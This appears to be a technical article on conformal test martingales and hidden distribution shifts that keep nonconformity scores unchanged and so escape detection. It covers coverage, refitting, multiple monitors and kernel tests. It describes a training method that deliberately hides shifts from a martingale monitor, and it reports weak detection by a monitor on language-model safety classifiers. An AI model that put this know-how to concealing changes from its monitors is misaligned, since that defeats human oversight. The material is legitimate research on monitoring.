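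The direction of the divergence can matter a lot. When types A and C disappeared from the clinic, leaving 70% B and 30% D, the divergence of the new distribution from the old was 0.92 nats, all of it hidden. The divergence of the old distribution from the new was infinite, because types A and C had made up 60% of the old patients and no longer occurred. For the move to (2, 2), the total is 2.667 nats in both directions, but the visible part is 0.196 nats averaged over old examples and 0.263 nats averaged over new ones.

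### The score that conceals nothing

If the score is the likelihood ratio t(z)/p(z), the hidden part of that shift is zero. Examples with the same score have become more or less common by the same factor, so their relative proportions have not changed. The formula for the closest hidden distribution gives the same result. The ratio p_S/t_S at a score is 1 divided by the score, so q*(z) = t(z) × p(z)/t(z) = p(z), which means the hidden distribution closest to t is p itself.

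For the move to (2, 2), the likelihood ratio ranks examples in the same order as x + y. The mean of this sum rises from 0 to 4 and its variance is 3, so its divergence is 16/6, or 2.667 nats, which is the full divergence of the shift. For the move to (20, 10), the likelihood ratio depends on x alone. The best score for detecting this covariate shift therefore ignores the label, whereas the best score for prediction uses only the label's distance from its predicted value.

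The likelihood ratio is also the best score for tests with a fixed sample. The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that a test between two fully specified distributions has the greatest chance of detection, for a given false alarm rate, if it rejects at high likelihood ratios. *Offline changepoint localization using a matrix of conformal p-values* (2025) introduced a conformal version, in which the optimal score is the likelihood ratio of the new distribution to the old. *Conformal changepoint localization* (2026) extends the argument to tests that compare one possible time of change with another.

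An optimal score depends on the new distribution, which an operator rarely knows. *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (2025) estimates a score and proves that the gap in power between this score and the true likelihood ratio shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Like the other two papers, it is about locating a change in data.

A score that is optimal for detecting one shift can completely conceal another. Hallberg Szabadváry wrote in January that cryptic pairs do not exist for scores that are optimal for detection, but the October paper makes clear that this is true only of the shift for which the score was designed. If the score is x + y and the means move to (5, −5), the sum keeps its distribution, and the score conceals all 50 nats of the shift. The absolute residual would reveal this move almost at once, because the mean residual changes by 7.5, or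 nearly 9 standard deviations. A score that depends on x alone cannot reveal any change in the relation between input and label as long as the inputs keep their distribution.

### Hidden shifts and shifts that are hard to detect

A visible part of 0.000025 nats is tiny, but it differs in kind from zero. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) gives an exact condition for the existence of a test that limits the false-alarm probability under every distribution in the null hypothesis and raises an alarm with probability 1 under every alternative (power one). Such a test exists if and only if there is a countable list of events, each depending on a finite number of examples, such that every alternative makes at least one event on the list more probable than any distribution in the null hypothesis does.

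Suppose first that an operator knows the old score distribution exactly. Any two different score distributions assign different probabilities to at least one event of the form "the score is at most q" or "the score is above q", where q is a rational number. A single test that covers all these events can therefore eventually detect every lasting change in the score distribution, however small. A hidden shift leaves the probability of every event about the scores unchanged, so no test of the scores can have power one against it.

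Detecting a shift is harder with a conformal martingale because it is not given the old distribution. Its null hypothesis allows the data to follow any distribution from the start, including the new one, so no event can be more probable under the new distribution than under every distribution in the null hypothesis. The only evidence of a change is that the early examples differ from the later ones.

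This is why, as described earlier, no detector with a limited false-alarm probability can be sure of finding every change at a fixed time. It may miss even a change that produces something completely new. Suppose that after the first 1,000 patients, a disease that never occurred before begins to affect 1 in 10,000. The divergence of the new distribution from the old is infinite, because a single case would prove the change to anyone who knew that the disease had been impossible. But the monitor's only evidence of this is that the first 1,000 patients didn't have the disease, and there would be about a 90% chance of that even if it had always been this common. So with α = 1%, no detector can find the change with a probability above about 1.1%. The rarer the disease, the closer this limit is to α.

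The divergence of the old distribution from the new, the direction used in Hallberg Szabadváry's paper, describes this situation better. The average log capital cannot exceed T times this divergence, as in the simulation with only 100 old examples. For the rare disease, the limit is 1,000 × 0.0001, or 0.1 nats. For the move to (2, 2), the absolute residual provides 0.196 nats per old example, so the history must contain at least 24 examples before the average log capital can reach the 4.6 nats needed for an alarm at 100. With the full data, two old examples would raise the limit above 4.6 nats.

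The divergence of the old scores from the new limits how much evidence of a visible change a short history can ever provide. After a long history, the divergence of the new scores from the old determines how quickly evidence can accumulate. As the history grows, the restarted method's probability of detecting any given visible change approaches 1, provided that its score retains some of the shift and that the distributions and the score stay the same.

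## What remains true of predictions under a hidden shift

A hidden shift can change the data distribution substantially without weakening the coverage guarantee of conformal prediction. The prediction sets and the martingale use the same p-values, so a shift that leaves the p-values uniform also preserves marginal coverage, the probability that a set contains the true label.

### Why coverage survives

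To build a 90% prediction set, conformal prediction computes the p-value the new example would have with each possible label and keeps the labels whose p-value is above 0.1. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this is the same as keeping every label whose score is at most a threshold calculated from the earlier scores. The set therefore misses the true label exactly when the p-value of the actual example is 0.1 or lower. The martingale bets on this same p-value. If the p-value is still uniform after a shift, the probability of a miss is still 10%.

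The p-values also stay independent, so the misses do too. At 90% coverage, the number of misses among 1,000 predictions averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 9.5, just as it would without the shift. The shift doesn't change the distribution of misses at any other coverage level either. An operator who calculates the threshold once and never updates it also gets the same coverage as before, since the probability of a score below that threshold doesn't change.

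*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that any shift affects the coverage guarantee only through the distribution of the scores. *Robust Validation* (2020) relies on the same fact to protect predictions against future shifts. Its prediction sets keep their coverage under every data distribution whose score distribution lies in a chosen set, because they use the largest threshold that any of these score distributions requires. If the chosen set contains only the old score distribution, this is the ordinary threshold, so ordinary conformal prediction keeps its coverage under every shift that leaves the score distribution unchanged.

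If a shift is nearly hidden, coverage falls only slightly. Coverage is the share of scores at or below the threshold, so it can't change by more than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the old and new cumulative score distributions. Paul and Kuchibhotla prove bounds of this kind for intervals built from ranks. When the noise in the city rose from 1 to 3 minutes and the noise in the countryside fell from 3 to 1.2, the largest gap was 4.4 percentage points and occurred at errors of about 1.1 minutes. The 90% intervals extend 3.8 minutes on either side of the prediction, where the gap is less than 0.1 percentage points.

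By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the score distributions is at most the square root of half their KL divergence. After a long history, a shift that is slow to detect can therefore lower coverage only slightly. If the divergence is 0.0001 nats per example, a gambler would need about 46,000 examples to reach a capital of 100, but coverage could fall by at most 0.7 percentage points.

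*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves a related bound that also applies when the operator refits the model. The bound uses the distance between the distribution of all the residuals and their distribution after the newest example swaps places with an earlier one. Coverage falls by at most the average of these distances over the earlier examples. In one example, the inputs form a time series, but the label is always a linear function of the input plus noise with a fixed distribution. The distance for the residuals then shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, while the distance for the full data sets does not shrink.

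### Interval widths in the January simulations

Hallberg Szabadváry also compared prediction interval widths in the two Gaussian simulations. The average width stayed the same after the hidden move to (20, 10), but after the visible move to (2, 2) the intervals were no longer valid and became clearly wider.

The second effect can be calculated for 90% intervals, which extend 1.42 on either side of the prediction x/2 before the change. The move to (2, 2) raises the average residual to 1, so coverage drops to about 69% at first. The threshold rises as the larger new scores enter the pool. After 10,000 new examples, the intervals are about 29% wider but still contain only about 83% of the new labels.

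Hallberg Szabadváry concludes from the hidden shift that the forecaster's beliefs are wrong only in ways that don't matter for the predictions. On this reading, a conformal martingale detects only "A-harmful" shifts, meaning shifts that disturb the p-values and therefore the guarantee.

That is accurate if the guarantee means marginal coverage at every level. But some A-harmful shifts do no harm to an operator who uses only 90% intervals. For example, if every error inside the intervals halves and the others stay the same, coverage remains 90%, but the p-values are no longer uniform and the martingale can raise an alarm. Conversely, and more seriously, a hidden shift can damage properties of the predictions that the guarantee does not include.

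### When the monitor uses another score

Coverage is safe only if the monitor's score determines the predictor's score. The simplest way to meet this condition is to use the same score for both. A monitor that uses signed residuals also protects the coverage of intervals based on absolute residuals, because the signed residual determines the absolute one.

A shift that a monitor of absolute residuals cannot detect can still make a one-sided bound fail more often. Suppose the errors in predicted delivery times follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 minute, and a firm promises that a delivery will take at most 1.28 minutes longer than predicted. This bound holds for 90% of deliveries. If the errors then keep their sizes but all become positive, it holds for only 80%, and the monitor does not detect the change.

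The loss of coverage can be much larger. Suppose the monitor divides each residual by the local noise level, while the prediction intervals use the plain absolute residual. When all inputs move from a region with noise level 1 to one with noise level 3, the monitor's scores keep their distribution, but the intervals' coverage falls from 90% to 42%.

In Hallberg Szabadváry's experiment with handwritten letters, the score ignored the label and the classifier could predict only digits. If a letter's true label is the letter itself, no prediction set contains it, so coverage drops to zero without an alarm.

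### Wider intervals and larger errors

Using the same score for the martingale and the prediction sets protects coverage under a hidden shift, but the sets can still change size. Suppose the score is the residual divided by the local noise level σ(x). The interval at input x is then the prediction plus or minus qσ(x), where q is the threshold. A hidden shift leaves q unchanged but can move the inputs to where σ(x) is different. If the noise is normal and the inputs move from noise level 1 to noise level 3, the width of a 90% interval rises from 3.3 to 9.9 and the average absolute error from 0.8 to 2.4, while the scores keep exactly the same distribution. The operator can see the wider intervals before any labels arrive, because their width depends only on the inputs.

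When the score is the absolute residual, a hidden shift changes neither the width of the prediction intervals nor the average absolute error. Every interval has width 2q, where q is the score threshold, and the absolute errors are the scores themselves, whose distribution stays the same. In general, a hidden shift preserves the average of any quantity that depends on the example only through its score.

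This principle also explains the unchanged widths in January, where the score was based on the true conditional density f(y | x). A prediction set with this score contains all labels whose density is at least some value t. Its width at x is

∫ 1 dy = ∫ f(y | x) × (1 / f(y | x)) dy,

where both integrals run over the labels in the set. The right-hand side is the average of 1/f(Y | x) over labels drawn at x, with labels outside the set counting as zero. It depends on the labels only through their scores. As long as f remains the true conditional density, no hidden shift can therefore change the average width. The same calculation with a sum in place of the integral applies to the number of labels in a classifier's prediction sets, if its probabilities are correct.

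### Accuracy with two classes and with more

Suppose a two-class classifier's score is 1 minus the probability it gives the true label. The score is below 0.5 exactly when that probability is above 50%, which makes the prediction correct. Accuracy is therefore the share of scores below 0.5, and a hidden shift can't change it. The only exceptions are ties, where both classes get exactly 50%.

With three classes, the score no longer determines whether the prediction was right. If the classifier gives the labels probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and the first is true, the prediction is right and the score is 0.6. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.4 and 0 and the second label is true, the score is again 0.6, but the prediction is wrong. If a stream switched from examples of the first kind to examples of the second, accuracy would fall from 100% to zero while every score stayed at 0.6. Prediction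 sets that include every label scoring at most 0.6 would grow from one label to two and would still contain the true one.

Whether the average loss changes depends on which loss is used. The log loss depends only on the probability given to the true label, so its average stays at 0.92. The average Brier score, which Podkopaev and Ramdas define as half the squared error over all the probabilities, rises from 0.27 to 0.36.

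That classifier is badly calibrated, since it gives a probability of only 0.4 to a label that is always true. But accuracy can also change when the probabilities are correct. Suppose that before a covariate shift, every patient has probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0 for four diagnoses. After the shift, half of the patients have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the other half have 0.25 for each diagnosis. In both populations, half of the scores are 0.5 and half are 0.75, so the shift is hidden. Accuracy falls from 50% to 37.5%, because the classifier is now right for half of the first group and a quarter of the second. Prediction sets that include every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.25 contain three diagnoses before the shift and two or four afterwards. Their average size is still three, as the calculation above implies.

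An operator can protect accuracy by choosing a score that shows whether the prediction was right. Podkopaev and Ramdas use the total probability the classifier gives to labels it ranks above the true one. If there are no ties, this score is 0 exactly when the prediction is right, so a hidden shift preserves accuracy for any number of classes.

Even with this score, the martingale's capital does not measure how far accuracy has fallen. The loss-tracking test of Podkopaev and Ramdas computes an upper confidence bound for the average loss on pre-deployment data and a lower confidence bound for the average loss since deployment. It gives a warning when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance, such as 5 percentage points of accuracy. The test requires labels, but it works for any bounded loss, including losses that cannot be computed from the nonconformity score.

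### Coverage for particular groups

Marginal coverage can stay the same while coverage for particular groups changes, as when two classes exchanged coverage of 100% and 80%. A covariate shift can have the same effect. Suppose two hospitals of equal size each have equal numbers of patients with noise levels 1 and 3, and the score is the absolute residual. The 90% intervals contain the true label for almost all of the low-noise patients and 80% of the high-noise patients. If one hospital then treats all the low-noise patients and the other all the high-noise patients, the pooled scores keep their distribution, but coverage at the second hospital falls from 90% to 80%.

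A hidden covariate shift leaves the threshold and the coverage at each input unchanged, so no individual patient's coverage has changed in this example. Coverage for a group defined by its inputs can change only if the mix of inputs within the group changes, and if the score is pivotal, the group's coverage stays the same even then.

The table assumes independent examples and a fixed score, which the monitor and the predictor share unless the table states otherwise.

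| Property | Does every hidden shift preserve it? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal coverage at every level | Yes | The monitor's score must determine the predictor's score |
| Average of a loss | Only for some losses | The loss must depend only on the score |
| Interval width, absolute residual | Yes | None |
| Interval width, residual divided by local noise | No | It survives if the average noise level stays the same |
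| Average set size, density or probability score | Only if the model is correct | The predicted densities or probabilities must be correct before and after the shift |
| Accuracy, two classes | Yes, ties aside | The score is 1 minus the probability of the true label |
| Accuracy, three or more classes | No | It survives if the score reveals whether the prediction was right |
| Coverage within a group | No | It survives a covariate shift if the score is pivotal |

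### Hiding shifts on purpose

If a model's losses keep their distribution when the data change, the model works as well as before. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) bases a training method on this fact. The method learns features that make the training data appear free of shift, and Majumdar hopes that a model based on these features will also work under larger shifts. He gives the example of a warehouse robot whose supervisor records only whether it succeeds with each object. If the robot fails equally often under any lighting and against any background, the supervisor cannot tell from the record that these have changed.

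The method keeps the training data in the order it was collected, because shuffling would erase the shifts. The model's encoder turns each input into a list of numbers, its features, and another part of the model predicts the label from them. A conformal martingale runs on the features and scores each example by its distance to the nearest other example. It compares only examples with the same label, to find changes in the inputs within each class. Training minimises the prediction loss plus a multiple of the martingale's average capital. Smooth approximations replace the ranks and the minimum distance, since training needs gradients. The encoder thus learns to drop information that lets the martingale's capital grow, unless dropping it would raise the prediction loss too much.

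Majumdar tested the method on three problems in which ordinary training relies on a misleading cue. In one, the input is two numbers, the first of which predicts the label with 75% accuracy. The sign of the second always matches the label at the start of training, but it is wrong 30% of the time by the end of training and 90% of the time in the test. Ordinary training relied heavily on the second number, and its accuracy fell sharply in the test. The new method ignored that number almost entirely and came close to 75%, the best possible accuracy without it.

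The second problem used images of digits whose colour was a similarly misleading cue. The new method performed about as well as invariant risk minimization, an established method that has to be given the times when the training distribution changed. In the third, a simulated robot learned to place a block in a bowl from 300 demonstrations, during which the colours of the table and bowl changed twice. On tests with new colours, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply, but the new method remained reliable.

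The results on the first problem were less stable than they appear in this comparison. Majumdar also varied the weight on the gambler's capital, training five times at each value, and average test accuracy ranged from 56% to 72%. It was 63% at the weight used in the main experiment. Training accuracy was a poor guide to choosing the weight. The weight with the highest training accuracy (74%) had a test accuracy of 57%, while the one with the lowest (67%) had a test accuracy of 72%.

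Majumdar describes three ways the method can fail. First, the training data may not vary in the same way as the test data. In the robot experiment, for example, only the green and blue components of the colours changed, so nothing in the training data would lead the encoder to ignore red. Second, the features may hide the shift from one detector but not from another. Third, some problems have no useful features that are free of shift, even though a stable rule for predicting the label exists. The method also needs a lot of computation, because the number of distances it computes grows with the square of the sequence length.

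The theory behind the method resembles the coverage argument, with the loss in place of the nonconformity score. Majumdar considers a detector that observes only whether each prediction is right or wrong. If an efficient detector of this kind would take a long time to detect the change from training to test data, the two error rates must be close. But a model could defeat such a detector during training by memorising every label, so the method applies its martingale to the features instead. The result then carries over only if the feature detector finds every change in the features at least as quickly as the loss detector finds changes in the losses. A conformal martingale does not meet this condition in general, because a change in the features can raise the error rate and still leave the p-values uniform.

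## Whether refitting or adding scores exposes hidden shifts

Every fixed score that is not one-to-one leaves some shifts hidden. Refitting the score as data arrive, or monitoring several scores at once, might expose them. In January 2026, Hallberg Szabadváry suggested that scores refitted on all the data may be less likely to miss these shifts than fixed ones. Each refit after the change includes new examples, so the score function changes and may stop giving old and new examples the same score distribution. Hallberg Szabadváry called this hypothesis speculative, and in the October paper wrote only that the set of hidden shifts changes as the score is refitted.

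### Shifts that refitting exposes

The conjecture holds for errors that change direction. Suppose again that standard normal delivery errors keep their sizes but all become positive, so a fixed model's average absolute error stays at 0.80. If the operator instead keeps refitting the model by least squares, every prediction will be 0.40 higher after 1,000 old and 1,000 new deliveries. The average absolute error will then be 0.86 for the old deliveries and 0.52 for the new ones, so the new p-values will tend to be high. After 1,000 old deliveries, a gambler who knew the form of the change would need roughly 230 new ones to raise the capital from 1 to 100, whereas no number would be enough with the fixed score.

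Refitting also breaks ties. In an earlier example, a classifier gave every patient probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for three diagnoses, and the third diagnosis then replaced the second. If the operator estimates these probabilities from the patients seen so far, the second and third are almost never exactly equal, so the two diagnoses have different ranks. A gambler could then detect the replacement after about 17 patients.

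A refitted score can even expose the move to (20, 10), if it depends on where the examples lie and not only on their errors. Suppose the score is the distance from an example to its nearest neighbour among all the others. After 10,000 old and 100 new examples, the new cluster has the same shape as the old one but is 100 times sparser, so its nearest-neighbour distances are typically 10 times as large. The average new p-value is then about 0.03. The signal fades as the new cluster fills up. Once there are as many new examples as old ones, the two clusters are equally dense and the p-values are uniform again, so the martingale has to grow large enough to detect the shift before then.

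### Shifts that stay hidden

Refitting does not expose a shift if the score depends on the examples only through a summary whose distribution the shift preserves. For instance, the operator might keep the prediction x/2 and repeatedly re-estimate only how common errors of each size are. After the move to (20, 10), the errors y − x/2 are still independent draws from their old distribution, so they are exchangeable and the refitted score's p-values stay uniform.

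The same argument applies to an image monitor that refits a simple model on the features from a frozen neural network. If a shift leaves the joint distribution of features and labels unchanged, refitting the simple model cannot expose it.

Refitting may also update the wrong part of the model. When the city and the countryside exchanged noise levels, the average delivery time in each region stayed the same. An operator who refits only these averages therefore gets nearly the same predictions as before, and monitoring absolute errors still practically fails to detect the exchange.

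Least squares regression is an intermediate case, because the residuals depend slightly on the positions of the inputs. The leverage of an example is the weight of its own label in its fitted value. An example with high leverage pulls the line towards itself, which shrinks its residual. If the noise has variance σ² and the leverage is h, the residual has variance (1 − h)σ².

Suppose there are 100 old inputs from a standard normal distribution and the first new input is x = 20. For a line through the origin, its leverage is its squared input divided by the sum of all squared inputs, or

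h = 400 / (100 + 400) = 0.80.

Also fitting an intercept gives almost the same value. The residual therefore shrinks to √0.2, or about 0.45, of its usual size, and the average p-value of this example is about 0.73. The move to (20, 10), which the fixed score hides, briefly shows up as an unusually small error.

The effect disappears quickly because the fitted line depends less on each example at x = 20 as more of them arrive. By the tenth new example, the leverage h has fallen to about 0.10 and the residual has 95% of its usual size. Even a gambler who knew how much each residual shrinks would gain only about 0.6 nats in total from the new examples, far below the 4.6 nats needed to reach a capital of 100. With 10,000 old inputs before the shift, the first new residual has 98% of its usual size, and the total gain is about 0.01 nats. Dividing each residual by √(1 − h), a standard correction,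 would remove most of this small signal.

### Shifts that refitting conceals

Refitting can also hide a shift that a fixed score would reveal. Suppose every delivery error rises by one standard deviation, which makes large absolute errors more common under a fixed model. If the operator refits on all the data, the predictions rise towards the new deliveries. When there are equally many old and new deliveries, the old errors are centred at −0.5 standard deviations and the new ones at 0.5. Their absolute values then have the same distribution, so the next p-value is uniform. As more new deliveries arrive, their absolute errors tend to be smaller than those of the old ones.

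The faster a model adapts, the sooner its errors stop revealing a change. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies forecasting systems in which a small adapter continually corrects a frozen model that predicts 96 steps ahead, and a conformal martingale monitors the adapter's own errors. The adapter absorbed a lasting change within one forecast horizon, but the frozen model's errors stayed high and could still be used to detect the change later. This is evidence against the conjecture as a general rule, although the adapter differs from the refitting that conformal theory allows.

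The theory requires the operator to refit on all examples, including the newest, and then recompute every score with the same function. Otherwise, extreme ranks can cause false alarms even when the distribution has not changed. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give the example of a score that is 0 for every earlier observation and 1 for anything else. If the data are continuous, the newest observation always has the highest score, so its p-value is below 1/n. A model that has memorised its training data causes the same problem when the operator compares its error on a new example with its errors on the training examples.

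The adapter also breaks the requirement because old scores stay in the pool without being recomputed. Han and colleagues simulated data from a process with constant parameters and allowed false alarms in 5% of runs, or 3 in 60. Every version that learned the noise level during the run raised an alarm in all 60 runs, while versions with a fixed noise level did so in 1 to 3. As the noise estimate converged, the average score rose from 90.2 to 96.1. Each new score therefore exceeded most of the older ones, and the learning process itself set off the alarms. Randomly permuting the stream did not help, but letting the estimate settle for 2,000 steps before monitoring did.

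On five real streams, fixing the noise level did not stop the alarms. One likely reason is that consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 target steps, which made their errors strongly dependent. In a simulation with a correct model and no learning, this overlap alone raised the number of runs with an alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59.

### Relearning the ranks

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas propose a method that learns a new ordering without going back to the data. It starts from a fixed base score and divides the stream into short blocks. After each block, it makes a histogram of the recent ranks, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. During the next block, it reorders the possible ranks so that the recently common ones are highest. For example, if many recent ranks fell between 0.4 and 0.5, the method moves that range to the top. The gambler can then use betting functions that only increase,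 whatever the original pattern was.

The reordering is valid because it depends only on earlier ranks. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that under exchangeability the reordered ranks are still independent and uniform. They also prove that the original and reordered ranks contain the same information, since each sequence can be computed from the other.

This second result rules out any gain against hidden shifts. The original ranks stay uniform, so the histogram shows only random fluctuations and no lasting pattern to learn. The method only learns how to bet using information that the base score retains. If that score is the absolute residual, reordering its ranks cannot recover the sign of the residual or the position of the input.

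### Replacing or combining scores

Recovering discarded information requires a different score. For the move to (20, 10), Hallberg Szabadváry suggests the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an example lies from the old mean, taking the variances and the correlation into account. In the example with a correlation of 1/2, its square is

D² = x² + (y − x/2)²/0.75.

The second term is the squared residual divided by its variance, so the distance depends on both the input's position and the size of the error. Before the shift, each term averages 1 and D² averages 2. After the shift, x² averages 401 and D² averages 402, so with a long history almost every new p-value is close to zero.

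The Mahalanobis distance also misses some shifts, because it does not depend on the direction in which an example lies from the mean. If all the residuals become positive but keep their sizes, neither x² nor the squared residual changes, so both the Mahalanobis distance and the absolute residual miss the shift.

Hallberg Szabadváry also considers a weighted average of the two scores, which detects the move to (20, 10), but warns that it may miss other changes. Different examples can have the same weighted sum, and the sum can even hide a shift that each score would reveal on its own. For example, the squared Mahalanobis distance D² is the sum of an input score, x², and an error score, the squared residual. Suppose that after a change every label equals its prediction and x² has the distribution that D² had before. The average of x² then doubles from 1 to 2 and the squared residual drops to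 zero, but their sum keeps its old distribution. Monitoring the residuals alone would detect this change within a few examples, because every new p-value would be near 1.

### Running several monitors

An operator can avoid such cancellation by running a separate martingale on each score. The alarm then misses only shifts that lie in every score's hidden class, but each martingale needs a higher threshold. If five martingales each raise an alarm at a capital of 100, the probability of at least one false alarm could be as high as 5%. To keep that probability to at most 1%, the Bonferroni correction allows each martingale 0.2%, which requires a capital of 500.

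The required evidence rises from 4.6 to 6.2 nats. This adds little delay if a monitor gathers evidence quickly. For the move to (2, 2), the absolute residual retains 0.263 nats per example, so the increase takes about six more examples. For the label shift that yielded 0.014 nats per example, it takes about 115 more. An extra monitor can therefore catch shifts that the others miss entirely, but it slows the detection of subtle shifts that they would have found anyway.

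*Testing Exchangeability for Multiple Sequences of P-values* (Boström, 2025) shows that a single martingale formed from the individual ones dominates the Bonferroni correction. With averaging, for example, if one of five martingales reaches 500, the average is at least 100 because the others cannot be negative. The average can also reach 100 before any single martingale reaches 500, such as when two of them are at 250.

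### When averaging is fair

A plain average is guaranteed to keep the 1% bound only if each martingale stays fair when the gambler also knows the other monitors' p-values. This condition can fail because another monitor's p-values may contain information about the data that the first monitor's do not. In the example with two coin tosses, the bet on the second toss was fair only to someone who had not seen the first toss, which a second monitor could reveal.

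Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, show that extra knowledge can inflate a conformal martingale's average capital. They ran one on tosses of a coin with a constant 30% chance of heads and stopped it at the first run of five tails. Over 10,000 repetitions, the average capital at stopping was 1.39, although a fair game should give at most 1. They also cite a warning by Vovk and colleagues that an average of several runs of the same martingale need not be a martingale, because each run breaks ties with different random numbers.

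At any single time chosen in advance, the average of the capitals still has an expected value of at most 1, but this does not control false alarms under continuous monitoring. An average of five capitals can reach 100 only if at least one of them does, so Ville's inequality alone guarantees a false-alarm probability of at most 5%, rather than 1%.

Choe and Ramdas repair the average by first shrinking each capital with a function called an adjuster. Their default adjuster replaces the highest capital e reached so far by

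(e − 1 − ln e) / (ln e)².

After adjustment, a capital of 100 counts as only about 4.5, and a capital of about 8,100 counts as 100. The average of the adjusted capitals is a valid measure of evidence at any stopping time, even if the operator uses the raw data to decide when to stop. But if only one of five monitors responds to a shift, its capital must reach about 60,000 before the adjusted average reaches 100. The Bonferroni correction requires only 500. It needs no adjuster because it relies on each monitor's probability of a false alarm, which does not depend on what else the operator knows. It is therefore the better choice here for an operator who only wants an alarm.

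Averaging martingales is always safe when they all bet on the same p-values. The crepes software tutorial *Conformal Test Martingales* averages the martingales from three betting schemes, run on house sales in date order. Their capital passed 100 after 6,181, 6,371 and 6,508 sales, and the average passed it after 6,372. Averaging protects against a poor choice of betting scheme but does not expose hidden shifts.

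### Class-wise martingales

Vovk found a case in which martingales on different p-values combine without penalty. One sequence of p-values ranks each example only among examples of its own class. The other ranks the classes, using a score that depends only on the label. If the two sequences break ties with independent random numbers, all the p-values in both sequences are independent and uniform under exchangeability. A gambler can therefore bet on them in turn with the same money, which multiplies the two capitals.

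The two martingales can also use different scores. On the Postal Service digits, Vovk multiplied a martingale for class proportions by a class-wise martingale whose score depended only on the distance to the nearest image of the same digit. The final capital was 5.16 × 10^43, compared with just over 10^18 for an ordinary conformal martingale. (These runs used the same random numbers for both sequences, so the guarantee holds only approximately, but Vovk found that the random numbers had little effect.)

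Class-wise ranking exposes any swap that changes the score distribution within a class. When an easy class and a hard class exchanged difficulty, the range of scores in one class shrank from 0–1.25 to 0–1. Betting on this change gains about 0.22 nats per example of that class, so the martingale can reach 100 in about 21 such examples. The change in the other class is even easier to detect because a fifth of the new scores are higher than any before.

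Neither the class-wise martingale nor one based on class averages detects a change in the proportions of the mirrored classes. A score that gives each label a different number fixes this, as it does for the equally probable diagnoses.

### Changes in dependence

Several monitors can miss a shift that changes only how their scores depend on each other. Suppose one monitor records whether each delivery goes to the city or the countryside, and another records the absolute error. If the two regions swap noise levels, both monitors still produce uniform p-values. But a gambler who could bet on the pair of scores, knowing the old and new noise levels, would gain about 1.8 nats per delivery and detect the shift after about three deliveries.

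Betting on pairs of p-values is difficult because the fair odds are unknown. Hallberg Szabadváry notes that under exchangeability each p-value in a pair is uniform, but the two may depend on each other in any way. In the delivery example, the two p-values were already dependent before the change, so a bet against independence would win without any shift. Vovk's method solves this when one of the scores has only a few values. Ranking each error only among deliveries to the same region makes its p-value independent of the region's p-value and exposes the exchange.

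Boström investigates the more general approach of merging several sequences of p-values into one. For example, a patient's age and prediction error might be unrelated at first, so that the average of their two ranks usually lies near the middle. If the oldest patients then start to have the largest errors and the youngest the smallest, the averages spread out towards both ends, even though the distribution of each score stays the same. To keep the test valid, the operator can compute this average for every patient in the pool and rank the averages again. Because the merged score is still a single number, some shifts leave its distribution unchanged and remain hidden.

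No combination of the scores can reveal a shift that leaves their joint distribution unchanged. In the January example, the input and the signed residual together determine the data point, so a test of their joint distribution would leave no shift hidden. Determining an image would take far more scores, and the operator would have to learn their joint distribution from limited data.

### Kernel tests

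Kernel two-sample tests compare whole examples instead of scores. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two examples are, such as exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between them. The test statistic, called the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is

(average similarity of two old examples) + (average similarity of two new examples) − 2 × (average similarity of an old and a new example).

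This kernel is characteristic, which means that the true discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are equal, so no shift is hidden in the exact sense. For the move to (20, 10), the first two averages are each 0.35 and the third is almost zero, so the discrepancy is 0.71. For the move to (2, 2), it is 0.45. The absolute residual reveals only the smaller move.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. The standard estimates compare examples in pairs, as Bhattacharyya and Ramdas explain in their review of these methods. A stream with 10,000 examples before the change and 10,000 after it contains about 200 million pairs. Faster versions divide the data into blocks, use sliding windows or approximate the kernel with random features, but their performance depends on settings such as block size or window length. Online RFF-MMD, which Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun introduced in 2025,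 uses no windows but still approximates the kernel.

A discrepancy above zero may also be too small to distinguish from random variation. Suppose the residuals keep their sizes but all become positive, the shift that neither the absolute residual nor the Mahalanobis distance detected. A kernel test can detect this shift in two dimensions with a moderate amount of data. If it affected only one of a thousand coordinates, the distances between examples would hardly change, and monitoring that coordinate's signed residual would reveal the shift much sooner than the kernel test.

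## What a monitoring report can claim when no alarm was raised

Ville's inequality limits the probability of an alarm when nothing has changed. An operator reporting a year without alarms can't rely on Ville's inequality alone to explain what that means, because it holds for every fair betting scheme, including one that never bets. Under that scheme the capital stays at 1, so the monitor never raises an alarm, whether or not anything has changed.

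In practice too, a test that rarely raises false alarms can be poor at detecting shifts. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, studied four classifiers that flag harmful prompts to language models. A conformal martingale on their scores raised false alarms in at most 1% of runs on unchanged data. But for one classifier, Llama Guard 3, it raised an alarm in only 13% of runs in which the share of changed scores in the stream rose gradually to 20%. A simpler test, which measures the largest gap between the distributions of recent and earlier scores, raised an alarm in 97% of those runs.

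The absence of an alarm is stronger evidence against a shift when the monitor is more likely to detect one. Suppose that 20% of deployments undergo a shift within a year, that the false-alarm probability is 1%, and that the monitor would detect a shift with a probability of 90%. A year without an alarm then lowers the probability that a shift has occurred from 20% to about 2.5%. If the shift would leave the distribution of the nonconformity scores unchanged, an alarm is equally probable with and without it, so the probability stays at 20%, even though the false-alarm guarantee is the same.

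### Why a monitor may raise no alarm

A monitor may raise no alarm because the data distribution has not changed, because it has changed but the scores have kept their distribution, or because the score distribution has changed but there is too little evidence of it so far. More data can reveal the third case, but it cannot distinguish the first two unless the monitor uses a different score.

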